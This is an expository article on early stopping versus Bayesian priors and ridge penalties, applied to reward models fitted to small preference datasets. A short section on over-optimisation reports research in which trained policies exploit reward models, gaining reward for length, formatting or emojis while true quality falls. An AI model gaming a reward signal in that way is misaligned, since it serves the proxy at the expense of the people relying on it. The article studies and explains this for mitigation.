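# Early stopping as regularisation in Bayesian and iterative fitting, and its use for reward models trained on few human preferences

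## Reward models, iterative fitting and what it means to stop early

Many statistical models have no formula that gives their best parameter values directly. Instead, an algorithm starts from a guess and improves it step by step until convergence, when further steps no longer change the result. Early stopping means taking the result before convergence. The unfinished fit often predicts new data better than the finished one, because the later steps tend to fit noise in the training data. Statisticians therefore treat early stopping as a kind of regularisation, the general name for methods that limit how closely a model fits its data. Most kinds of regularisation change the quantity that the algorithm minimises, usually by adding a penalty on large parameters. *EarlyStopping* (2025), which introduces a Python package of stopping rules, explains that early stopping leaves that quantity unchanged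 and only requires choosing the number of iterations.

Like early stopping, a Bayesian prior limits how closely a model fits its data, and statisticians have long asked how far one can replace the other. The question has a newer application in reward models, which score answers and are trained to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. Developers use the scores to train language models, pick the best of several candidate answers and filter data (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). Reward models learn from comparisons, each of which records a human judgement that one of two answers is better. A collection of comparisons is called a preference dataset.

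Reward models meant to fit one person's taste are ordinarily trained on few comparisons. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) adapts a reward model to each new user of a summarisation dataset from 50 comparisons, and *PerSPL* (2026) also uses a small set per new user. Suppose a team has 300 comparisons and a pretrained language model with billions of parameters. The model can reproduce all 300 judgements, including the mistaken ones, and a fair number will be mistaken. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the labellers who supplied comparisons for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and labellers erred independently, each labeller would be wrong about 16% of the time, or on roughly 50 of the 300 pairs. This figure is only a rough guide, because some of the disagreement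 is surely a difference of taste.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Training usually starts from a language model that already writes passable answers. Ouyang and colleagues removed the final layer, which produces words, and had the network output a single number instead. To connect that number to human choices, they and most others rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

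$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, so comparisons can determine only the difference between rewards. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

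The quantity to minimise is the log loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the observed choices. Over $n$ comparisons, with $y_i^+$ the preferred answer to prompt $x_i$ and $y_i^-$ the rejected one, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^-)\big)$$

Log loss is 0.69 on any comparison where the model gives each answer a probability of one half. It falls to 0.05 if the model scores the right answer higher by 3, and rises to 3.05 if it scores the wrong answer higher by 3, so log loss penalises confident errors heavily. Minimising it is the same as maximising the likelihood, the probability of the observed choices under the model.

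Gradient descent minimises the loss by repeatedly adjusting the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that lowers it fastest. Each comparison's contribution to the gradient is weighted by $1 - \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, the probability that the model gives to the answer the labeller rejected. At the start, every comparison has a weight of about one half. Later, a comparison that the model gets right by a difference of 3 has a weight of about 0.05, while one that it gets wrong by the same amount has a weight of about 0.95. If the comparisons that the model still gets wrong are mostly labelling mistakes, those mistakes account for a growing share of the total weight. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) similarly concludes that, for a model trained on noisy ratings of single answers, the erroneous signal dominates the gradient where a label is likely to be wrong.

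Reward models can overfit even when the labels are clean. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the training loss on the comparisons with the strongest preferences fell rapidly to zero while the model learned surface patterns. Training on the fifth of the data with the weakest preferences significantly worsened performance on the test set.

An epoch is one full pass of training over the dataset, and developers usually train reward models for just one. The number of epochs can understate how often a model trains on the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together, the model overfit in a single epoch. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt as one unit prevented this overfitting.

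### Prior, posterior and posterior mode

Suppose three people compare answers A and B, and all three prefer A. Let $d$ be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The likelihood is $\sigma(d)^3$, which keeps rising as $d$ grows, so without a prior, the fit never converges. Each further step moves the predicted probability that a person prefers A closer to 1, from only three comparisons.

The prior is a probability distribution over the parameter before the data come in. Take a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which treats differences beyond 2 as rare. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior, the distribution after the data:

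$$p(d \mid \text{data}) \propto e^{-d^2/2}\,\sigma(d)^3$$

The posterior is highest at its mode, the most probable value of $d$. Setting the derivative of the log posterior to zero gives $3(1 - \sigma(d)) = d$, so $d \approx 0.88$ and the next person has a 71% chance of preferring A. Minimising the summed log loss plus a penalty of $d^2/2$ gives the same number, which is why statisticians also call the posterior mode a penalised maximum-likelihood estimate.

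The posterior gives about a 12% chance that $d$ is negative, which would make B the better answer. A single value of $d$, such as the posterior mode, cannot express this uncertainty. Averaging the prediction over the whole posterior changes it only slightly here, from 71% to 69%.

Gradient descent on the log loss alone, starting from $d = 0$, also passes through 0.88 as $d$ increases. Stopping there would give the same answer as using the prior, without having to specify one, but it would require knowing where to stop.

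### Four things that "stopping early" can mean

The phrase covers four different acts, and one classical method shows three of them side by side. Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, write each item's strength as $\lambda_i$, which corresponds to $e^{r_i}$ above, and give the strengths a gamma prior with shape $a$ and inverse scale $b$. Their algorithm then repeats one update until convergence:

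$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \frac{a - 1 + w_i}{b + \sum_{j \neq i} \dfrac{n_{ij}}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of comparisons item $i$ has won, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. The prior has the same effect on the numerator as $a - 1$ extra wins for every item.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the prior is flat and the update moves towards the maximum-likelihood estimate. Stopping this maximum-likelihood fit before it converges is early stopping in its most familiar sense. All the regularisation comes from the starting point and the number of steps. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) uses early stopping for reward models, ending each round of reward training once the training loss has changed by less than 10% three times in a row. The rule's stated purpose is to learn as much as possible from little data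 without overfitting.

With any other setting of $a$ and $b$, the same loop moves towards the posterior mode, so stopping early halts a fit that already includes a prior. The same can be done in any penalised gradient descent and in variational inference, which adjusts a simple distribution until it resembles the posterior. It can also be done in expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and re-estimating the parameters. Caron and Doucet's update is an EM algorithm. Taken literally, early stopping in Bayesian fitting refers to this case, in which the prior already regularises the fit and stopping early regularises it further, in a way that isn't written into the model. Most of the evidence, however, concerns the plain maximum-likelihood fit. *Hyperparameter Selection via Early Stopping for Bayesian Semilinear PDEs* (2025) notes that researchers generally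 apply early stopping outside the Bayesian setting, even though the penalised estimates they apply it to are also posterior modes.

Caron and Doucet also built a Gibbs sampler, which draws random values of the strengths in turn so that, after a long run, the draws follow the posterior itself. Stopping a sampler early has little in common with stopping an optimiser early, because a sampler has no optimum to overshoot and a longer run only approximates the same posterior more accurately. The draws from a short run still depend on where the sampler started, which is a numerical error with no particular tendency to improve predictions.

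The remaining way to stop early is to halt the policy's training, which happens after the reward model is finished. The policy is the model that produces the answers and learns to score well on the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained policies against reward models while a larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. They tested a common safeguard, the KL penalty, which penalises the policy for drifting from its starting behaviour, and found that its effect on the gold score was similar to that of early stopping. Halting the policy's training limits how strongly the policy is optimised against the reward model but leaves the reward model unchanged. People easily confuse this with halting the reward model's own fit, because both are part of the same pipeline and aim to limit the harm from an imperfect reward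 model.

### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Two separate failures lie behind that confusion. One is overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its training data and so predicts worse on new data from the same source. The language-model company Cohere saw this while training a Bradley-Terry reward model for *Command A* (2025). Its reward models memorised their comparisons, and performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same data. The first stage of the final recipe used about four million samples, so a large dataset does not guarantee protection against overfitting.

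Over-optimisation is training a policy against a learned reward for so long that true quality falls while the learned reward keeps rising. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives a clear example. The researchers listed the ways a policy had exploited their reward model and trained a new reward model on examples of them. The new model was about as accurate as the old one on the test set. When they trained a policy against it, scores on the MindEval benchmark rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Most of the exploits the policy used were new.

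An overfitted reward model predicts fresh comparisons from the original source badly, so testing on them will reveal overfitting, but it can miss over-optimisation entirely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that optimisation changes which answers the policy produces, and may move it to answers that were rare or absent in the preference dataset. A reward model can be badly wrong about those answers even if it is accurate on every kind of answer it has seen.

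Scarce data is a cause of both overfitting and over-optimisation. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, trace over-optimisation to reward models that learn from limited comparisons and so can only approximate what people value. Policies then earn reward for length, formatting or emojis. The shared cause does not establish that a cure for overfitting would also cure over-optimisation.

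### Three positions and what divides them

One position is that early stopping works adequately as a prior. In the 2011 blog post *Early stopping and penalized likelihood*, the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that "everybody knows" that stopping a maximum-likelihood fit early gives roughly the posterior mode under some prior centred at the starting point. A reward model starts from a pretrained network that already contains a great deal about what good answers look like, so it makes sense to stay near it.

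Gelman preferred to state the prior and finish the fit instead of stopping early. Tarshish and colleagues (2026) defend this position more sharply in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*. They examined a network whose starting weights other researchers had prepared to encode a Bayesian prior, and which then trained on a new task for only 6 to 15 epochs. When it trained on 10 or 100 examples for about 55 epochs, its loss on new data rose, most clearly where the test data overlapped little with the training examples. They argue that a prior should be part of the quantity the fit minimises, so that it continues to influence the fit however long training lasts.

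Both camps end up with a single reward function. The third position is to keep a distribution over reward functions, so that whoever uses the rewards can see where they are uncertain, as with the 12% in the example above. Early stopping can also produce a distribution. *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference* (2015) treats gradient descent from many random starts as a distribution that gradually concentrates around the posterior mode. Stopping before it has fully concentrated preserves some of the spread, and the result can serve as an approximation to the posterior.

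Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can find the right stopping point. If a team sets aside 30 of its 300 comparisons to watch for overfitting, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and the differences between neighbouring stopping points are likely to be smaller than that.

The benefit of early stopping or a prior also depends on how much reward models overfit in practice. Cohere saw a collapse on the second epoch, whereas Malik and colleagues found that training for more than one epoch can help. If training to completion often does little damage, either method has less to correct.

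The last dispute is over whether a better fit protects the policy. Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, and found weak evidence for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, likewise expect a reward model trained on few comparisons to be more prone to over-optimisation. But stopping the fit early on the same 300 comparisons adds no information about what people prefer, unlike collecting more comparisons.

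## The case that stopping early works like a prior

The case is strongest in least-squares regression, where the stopped fit and the fit with a prior both have exact formulas. A least-squares model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, and fitting it means finding the weights that minimise squared error on the training data. A reward model that learned from numerical ratings and adjusted only its last layer would be an example. Reward models that learn from comparisons minimise log loss instead, so the least-squares results apply to them only by analogy.

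### Inverse problems, neural networks and boosting

By the 1970s, applied mathematicians were stopping iterations early when recovering a function from a smoothed and slightly noisy record, a problem like recovering a sharp photograph from a blurred one. Blurring nearly erases fine detail, so exact inversion has to magnify what remains, along with the noise. Landweber iteration approaches the inverse gradually. Each step applies the blur to the current guess and uses the difference between the result and the record to correct the guess. Strand (1974), in *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration*, studied how this kind of iteration responds to each of the blurring operator's component patterns and derived a way to shape the response. Broad patterns come back within a few steps and fine ones much later, so stopping early leaves out most of the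 magnified noise. The textbook *Rank-Deficient and Discrete Ill-Posed Problems* uses the term "filter factors" for the fractions of each pattern recovered after a given number of steps. In its simplest form, Landweber iteration is gradient descent on the squared error.

Morgan and Bourlard (1989), in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, found that neural networks also need to be stopped early. They trained networks to sort noisy points into 16 classes, using only 64 training points. Their largest network had 128 hidden units and ten times as many weights as numbers in the training data. Between 5,000 and 10,000 iterations, its accuracy on the training points rose from 47% to 91%, while its accuracy on fresh points fell from 40.5% to 28.1%. A network with 8 hidden units lost only about one percentage point on fresh points over the same iterations. In their work on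 speech recognition, they tested the network on separate data after every iteration and stopped when the results no longer improved.

Boosting fits a simple predictor to the data, then repeatedly fits another to the errors that remain. *Boosting with the L2-Loss* (Bühlmann and Yu, 2002) gives an exact formula for the version that uses squared error. If a single fit captures a fraction $c$ of some pattern in the data, the model has captured $1-(1-c)^{m+1}$ of it after $m$ refits. After twenty refits, it has captured 89% of the pattern if $c$ is 0.1, but only 2% if $c$ is 0.001. The number of refits therefore controls how much of each pattern enters the model, just as a smoothing parameter would. At convergence the model reproduces the training data exactly, noise included, and Bühlmann and Yu advise against going that far.

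### Gradient flow and ridge regression

Gradient descent on squared error follows the same kind of formula, and it becomes simpler still when the steps are infinitely small. This limit is called gradient flow, and it measures progress by a continuous time $t$ instead of a number of steps. Let $y$ hold the $n$ responses, let $X$ hold the features with one row per training example, and let $\beta$ be the coefficients. Starting from $\beta = 0$, gradient flow obeys

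$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{1}{n}X^\top(y - X\beta)$$

Using the eigenvectors of $X^\top X/n$ as coordinates splits this into separate equations. Each eigenvector is a direction in feature space, a weighted combination of the original features. If the features have mean zero, its eigenvalue $s$ is the variance of the data along that direction. When $s$ is large, the training examples vary a lot along the direction and so provide a lot of information about its coefficient. In a preference dataset, a direction with small $s$ would be a property in which the two answers seldom differ.

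Write $b$ for the coefficient in one direction and $\hat b$ for its least-squares estimate, the value at convergence. Then

$$\frac{db}{dt} = s(\hat b - b), \qquad b(0)=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b(t) = \left(1-e^{-ts}\right)\hat b$$

At time $t$, the fitted coefficient along a direction with variance $s$ has reached a fraction $1-e^{-ts}$ of its least-squares value. Coefficients along high-variance directions approach that value first, and those along low-variance directions may take thousands of times as long.

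Ridge regression gets its shrinkage from a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert y-X\beta\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

If the noise is Gaussian, the result is the posterior mode under a Gaussian prior centred at zero, with the same variance in every direction. In a single direction, ridge minimises $s(b-\hat b)^2+\lambda b^2$, which gives

$$b = \frac{s}{s+\lambda}\,\hat b$$

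Both methods therefore multiply each least-squares coefficient by a fraction that grows with $s$. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) point out in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that no rule for converting $t$ into $\lambda$ makes the two fractions agree in every direction. Setting $\lambda = 1/t$ brings them fairly close, as the values for $t=10$ and $\lambda=0.1$ illustrate.

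| Variance $s$ of the direction | Fraction kept by gradient flow | Fraction kept by ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

### Why shrinkage in weak directions helps

The least-squares estimate of a coefficient has variance $\sigma^2/(ns)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the responses. With 100 examples and $\sigma^2=1$, the variance is 0.01 in a direction with $s=1$ and 1 in a direction with $s=0.01$. If the true coefficient is 0.5 in both directions, the least-squares estimate in the weak direction has an expected squared error of 1, four times that of guessing zero.

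Stopping at $t=10$ keeps less than a tenth of this unreliable estimate, which cuts its variance from 1 to 0.009. The fit now underestimates the coefficient on average, which adds a squared bias of 0.20, but the total error still falls from 1 to 0.21. In the strong direction, the fit has practically converged by $t=10$, so stopping there leaves the error at 0.01.

If the true coefficient in the weak direction were 2 instead of 0.5, the squared bias would be 3.3, and stopping early would be about three times worse than running to convergence. So early stopping helps only if coefficients are small where the data are uninformative. The ridge penalty with $\lambda=0.1$ relies on the same assumption and performs almost the same, with an error of 0.21 when the coefficient is 0.5 and 3.3 when it is 2.

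### How close the two methods come

Ali and colleagues turned this resemblance into a guarantee. Their main measure is estimation risk, the expected squared distance between the estimated and the true coefficients. With $b_i$ now the true coefficient in direction $i$, the risk of gradient flow at time $t$ is

$$\sum_i \left[\, b_i^2 e^{-2ts_i} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\frac{(1-e^{-ts_i})^2}{s_i} \right]$$

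and the risk of ridge is

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda^2 b_i^2 + \sigma^2 s_i/n}{(s_i+\lambda)^2}$$

In both sums, the part with $b_i^2$ is squared bias and the part with $\sigma^2$ is variance. The proof sets $\lambda=1/t$, writes $x$ for $ts_i$ and compares the sums term by term. Since $e^{-x}\le 1/(1+x)$, gradient flow never has more bias than ridge. It can have more variance, because it shrinks less, but $1-e^{-x}$ is at most 1.2985 times $x/(1+x)$, so its variance is at most 1.6862 (the square of 1.2985) times that of ridge.

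The estimation risk of gradient flow is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge with $\lambda=1/t$. The bound holds at every stopping time, for any true coefficients and any set of features. It also holds for predictions at the training inputs. For predictions at new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved it only on average over a spherical prior, which gives every direction the same expected squared coefficient. They said they did not know whether it held for every set of true coefficients.

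The factor of 1.69 compares the methods at matched settings, which needn't be the best setting for either. When each method uses its own best setting, the Bayes risk of gradient flow (its risk averaged over the spherical prior) is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. The ratio can't fall below 1 because, under this prior, ridge with the best penalty is optimal among methods of this kind. In the main simulation, with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the largest ratio at matched settings was 1.2164, and the ratio with each method at its best setting was 1.0036. Early stopping therefore raised the Bayes risk by less than half a percent there, provided that one knew when to stop. Results were broadly similar with correlated, heavy-tailed or binary features, and with more examples than features.

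Under the spherical prior, the best ridge penalty is $\lambda^* = \sigma^2p/(r^2n)$, where $p$ is the number of features and $r^2$ is the expected squared length of the true coefficient vector. Ali and colleagues could not derive a matching formula for the best stopping time, and they proved their bound on the optimum without one.

### The prior that early stopping implies

Early stopping also corresponds exactly to a prior of its own. Ali and colleagues' Lemma 4 establishes that the stopped estimate is the unique minimiser of the squared error plus a quadratic penalty, whose weight in each direction is

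$$q(s) = \frac{s}{e^{ts}-1}$$

Replacing $\lambda$ with $q(s)$ in the ridge formula gives $1-e^{-ts}$, the fraction that gradient flow keeps. At $t=10$, the penalty weight $q(s)$ is 0.095 in a direction with $s=0.01$, 0.058 at $s=0.1$ and about 0.00005 at $s=1$. It never exceeds $1/t$ and approaches that value only in the weakest directions. Early stopping is thus equivalent to a ridge penalty that is close to zero in the directions the data cover well.

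With Gaussian noise, this penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2/(nq)$ in each direction, and the stopped estimate is the exact Bayes estimator under that prior. In the example with 100 examples and $\sigma^2=1$, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.32 in the weak direction and about 15 in the strong one, while the ridge prior has 0.32 in both. Gelman recorded the rule of thumb that a stopped fit is roughly a posterior mode, and in least squares this holds exactly.

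Strictly speaking, though, a prior describes what is known before the data come in, and this one depends on the features of the training examples. Suppose a second team studies the same question but collects examples that vary widely in the previously weak direction, raising $s$ from 0.01 to 1. If the team stops at the same $t$, the implied prior standard deviation for that coefficient rises from 0.32 to 15, although nobody has learned anything about the coefficient.

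A defender can answer that regression takes the features as given and models only the responses, and that the implied prior doesn't depend on the responses. This is fair if the team fixes $t$ before it sees the responses. If it picks $t$ by tracking error on held-out examples, the implied prior depends on the responses too. The same objection applies to a ridge penalty tuned on held-out data, so it isn't a reason to prefer ridge as people commonly use it.

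The implied prior also depends on the algorithm. Adding momentum to gradient descent, so that each step carries over part of the previous one, brings the stopped fit closer to ridge. In *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022) found that the stopped fit's risk is at most 1.54 times that of ridge at matched settings, now with $t=\sqrt{2/\lambda}$. With the best settings, the ratio of Bayes risks is between 1 and 1.035.

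Other algorithms imply quite different penalties. Coordinate descent, which updates one coefficient at a time, is related to a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, according to the survey of earlier work in *Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression* (2025). That penalty tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) gives a general method for finding the explicit penalty that a stopped algorithm is comparable to, and applies it to mirror descent, a family of methods that includes gradient descent.

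Conjugate gradients, a faster method for the same least-squares problem, doesn't fit the pattern of Lemma 4. *Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression* (2025) notes that its estimates are non-linear in the responses. A quadratic penalty that depends only on the features always gives linear estimates, so no such penalty can reproduce a stopped conjugate-gradient fit. An engineer who switches optimisers for speed may therefore change the prior without meaning to.

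### When stopping beats ridge

A prior that barely shrinks the well-covered directions helps when those directions carry most of the signal. For example, a model might be fitted to 100 examples with noise variance 1, where one direction has $s=1$ and a true coefficient of 5, and fifty directions have $s=0.01$ and true coefficients of zero. Least squares run to convergence then has a prediction error of 0.51 at the training inputs, excluding the noise that no method can remove. The best ridge penalty, about 0.03, reduces this error to 0.062, while the best stopping time, between 5 and 6, reduces it to 0.012.

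Ridge does worse because a single $\lambda$ sets the shrinkage in both the strong and weak directions. At $t=10$, gradient flow has learned all but 0.005% of the strong coefficient while shrinking the noisy estimates in the weak directions to 9.5% of their size. Ridge can match that accuracy on the strong coefficient only with $\lambda$ near 0.00005, which leaves the noisy estimates at 99.5% of their size.

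Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, proved a general version of this advantage for well-specified linear regression, where the true relationship is linear and the noise averages to zero. For any ridge penalty, there is a stopping time at which gradient descent's excess risk on new data is at most a constant times that of ridge. This largely settles the question Ali and colleagues left open, because it no longer requires every direction to matter equally on average. However, the proof adds assumptions about the distribution of the features and limits how strong the signal can be relative to the noise.

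No such guarantee holds in the other direction. Wu and colleagues describe problems in which even the best ridge penalty is polynomially worse than gradient descent, meaning that its disadvantage grows as a power of the number of examples $n$. In these problems, the variances of the directions fall off like $i^{-a}$, where $i$ is a direction's rank, and $r$ measures how strongly the signal concentrates in the high-variance directions. When $r \le 1$, the error of both methods falls at the best possible rate as $n$ grows. When $r > 1$, gradient descent still achieves the best rate, with an error of order $n^{-2ar/(1+2ar)}$, while the worst-case error of ridge falls no faster than $n^{-2a/(1+2a)}$.

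For example, with $a=2$ and $r=3$, ten times as much data cuts the error of gradient descent by a factor of about 8.4 and that of ridge by about 6.3. Statisticians call this limit on ridge saturation. Yao and colleagues noticed in 2007 that early stopping might avoid it, but they could compare only the best upper bounds known at the time.

These results concern rates, so they are less informative about small datasets. Wu and colleagues leave the constant factor unspecified and note that it can exceed 1.69. For a team with 300 examples, it would matter a great deal whether the factor was 1.1 or 5. The team would also need to know whether its signal lies in the directions along which its data vary most. If a pretrained language model's representations vary most along the qualities that people care about, early stopping should work better than a standard ridge penalty, but neither Ali and colleagues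 nor Wu and colleagues tested this.

Wu and colleagues also compared gradient descent with one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses each example once and updates the coefficients after each. This matters for reward models, which developers usually train for a single epoch. Neither method is always better. In one constructed problem, a single direction carries all the signal and at least $n^2-1$ others have tiny variances. Even with the best stopping time, the error of gradient descent falls no faster than $n^{-0.2}$, while that of SGD falls roughly like $1/n$.

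Together, the tiny variances act like an extra ridge penalty on gradient descent, even at convergence. In other problems SGD does worse, since a single pass may be too short to learn the signal. When the variances decay quickly and smoothly, gradient descent is at most a constant factor worse than SGD.

### When ridge beats stopping

Ridge has the advantage if the signal is spread evenly over all directions. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, assumed such a signal and proved that gradient descent without a penalty does not quite reach the accuracy of ridge with the best penalty at any stopping time. The exceptions are trivial, such as when all directions with nonzero variance have the same variance, so that one value of $\lambda$ reproduces the stopped fit exactly. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*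 (2026) reports a similar result for kernel regression, which in effect applies least squares to a very large set of features. In its model, ridge with the best penalty attains the optimal bound, but gradient flow stopped at any finite time does not.

This is consistent with Wu and colleagues. Stark and Steinberger state that their results fail if, for example, the true coefficients lie entirely along the direction with the highest variance. Early stopping does best in problems of that kind. For evenly spread signals, the bound of 1.22 from Ali and colleagues still limits how much early stopping can lose.

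Stark and Steinberger also ran the descent on an objective that already contained a ridge penalty. If the penalty is at or above its best value, the error on new data falls with every iteration, so stopping early only makes predictions worse. Variance still rises as training continues, but bias falls faster. With a weaker penalty, stopping early can help. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) gives conditions under which it does, and the benefit shrinks as the penalty grows. In least squares, early stopping can therefore compensate for a prior that is too weak, but it doesn't improve the fit when the prior is already strong enough.

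### Starting from a pretrained model

All the formulas so far start from zero, whereas most of a reward model's parameters start from a pretrained language model. Stark and Steinberger's formula for gradient descent allows any starting point. For gradient flow without a penalty, it becomes

$$b(t) = \left(1-e^{-ts}\right)\hat b + e^{-ts}\,b_0$$

where $b_0$ is the starting value in that direction. The stopped estimate is a weighted average of what the new data suggest and what the model began with, and it relies on the starting value most where the new data are least informative. The implied prior is now centred on the pretrained model, whereas an ordinary ridge penalty would pull the coefficients back towards zero unless someone recentred it.

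In a direction where the training data have no variance, the weight on the starting value is 1 at every $t$, so the coefficient never moves. A linear model with 300 examples and a million features has at least 999,700 such directions, and the stopping time therefore affects at most 300. Part of the apparent benefit of stopping early comes from good starting values in the other directions, and it would remain if the fit ran to convergence.

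It is less certain whether this picture carries over to a large network. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) argues that stopping early while fine-tuning a language model from its pretrained weights is "roughly" equivalent to kernel ridge regression, with the total length of the steps acting as the penalty setting. However, the best stopping time in its theory cannot be computed in practice. Wu and colleagues are more cautious about going beyond linear regression. Their proofs depend on exact formulas for both estimators, which are generally not available for other models, and they leave open how early stopping would compare with a ridge penalty in logistic regression.

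## Stopping early when the data are choices between two answers

The least-squares results rely on exact formulas that don't exist for log loss. Unlike least squares, which always has a finite solution, log loss often has none when the preference dataset is small, and the rewards then grow for as long as training continues.

### Comparisons as logistic regression

The layer that outputs the reward is usually a small linear one on top of the network's final hidden state, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. The hidden state is a list of numbers that the network computes from the prompt and answer. Write $\phi(x,y)$ for that list and $w$ for the weights of the linear layer, so that the reward is $w^\top\phi(x,y)$. The preferred answer then beats the rejected one by

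$$r_i^+ - r_i^- = w^\top z_i, \qquad z_i = \phi(x_i,y_i^+) - \phi(x_i,y_i^-)$$

and the log loss becomes

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1+e^{-w^\top z_i}\right)$$

This is the loss of logistic regression, the standard linear method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the feature differences $z_i$ as inputs. The match is exact if only the last layer is trained. Training the whole network changes the features during the fit, so results about logistic regression then apply only by analogy.

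Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the version Caron and Doucet fitted, which gives every item its own parameter, is also logistic regression. The input for each comparison is a list with a 1 for one item, a −1 for the other and zeros for the rest.

### Why a few comparisons leave no finite fit

Data are separable if some $w$ gives the preferred answer the higher reward in every training comparison. Doubling such a $w$ doubles every reward difference and lowers the loss, so no finite $w$ minimises it. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes this problem to the labels. A recorded choice sets a target probability of 1, even if the labeller only slightly preferred the winner, and the Bradley-Terry model reaches 1 only when the reward difference is infinite.

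When there are more parameters than comparisons, the data are almost always separable. Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the team has 300 comparisons. Requiring $w^\top z_i = 1$ for every comparison gives 300 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which have a solution as long as no $z_i$ is a linear combination of the others. This is true whatever the labels are, so the data would still be separable if someone flipped 50 of them at random.

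Logistic regression can lack a finite maximum-likelihood estimate even when it has fewer parameters than observations. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) proved that, with Gaussian features, there is a sharp threshold in the ratio of parameters to observations. Above it, a large dataset almost certainly has no finite estimate. If the labels are coin flips, the threshold is one parameter for every two observations, or 150 parameters for 300 comparisons. The threshold is lower when the features help predict the labels.

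When every item has its own parameter, the condition for a finite fit is that, however the items are split into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. Fang and colleagues credit this result to Ford in 1957. An item that wins all its comparisons violates the condition. In many preference datasets each answer appears in just one comparison, so fitting separate parameters would make the reward difference in every pair infinite. A reward model can learn from such data only because its features are shared between answers.

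The problem also arises without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons, with a reward implied by the policy's probabilities. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that if every answer has its own parameter and appears in one comparison, the best DPO fit gives each rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the strength of the KL penalty.

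*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) calls the drift of predicted preferences towards 1 "over-optimization", and adds a KL term to the reward model's loss to keep the optimum finite. This drift is a failure in fitting the reward model, though, and can occur before any policy training begins.

### Growing rewards and a settling direction

The direction of $w$ determines which of two answers scores higher, and its length determines how confident the predictions are. On separable data, the length grows without limit under gradient descent, while the direction converges. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) showed that the limit is the maximum-margin direction, which is the $w$ of length 1 that makes the smallest reward difference on the training comparisons as large as possible.

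This happens because each comparison's weight in the gradient is about $e^{-m}$ once the model gets it right by a large difference $m$. A comparison with a difference of 5 then has about 150 times the weight of one with a difference of 10. If $w$ doubles in length, the ratio rises to about 22,000. Late in training, the few comparisons with the smallest differences therefore determine how the direction of $w$ changes. In a noisy dataset, these are likely to include labelling mistakes.

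These changes are slow. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) sets out the known rates. After $t$ steps, the training loss is of order $1/t$, the length of $w$ is of order $\log t$, and the remaining misalignment with the maximum-margin direction shrinks roughly like $1/\log^2 t$. Doubling the length that $w$ has reached after $t$ steps therefore takes about $t^2$ steps in total.

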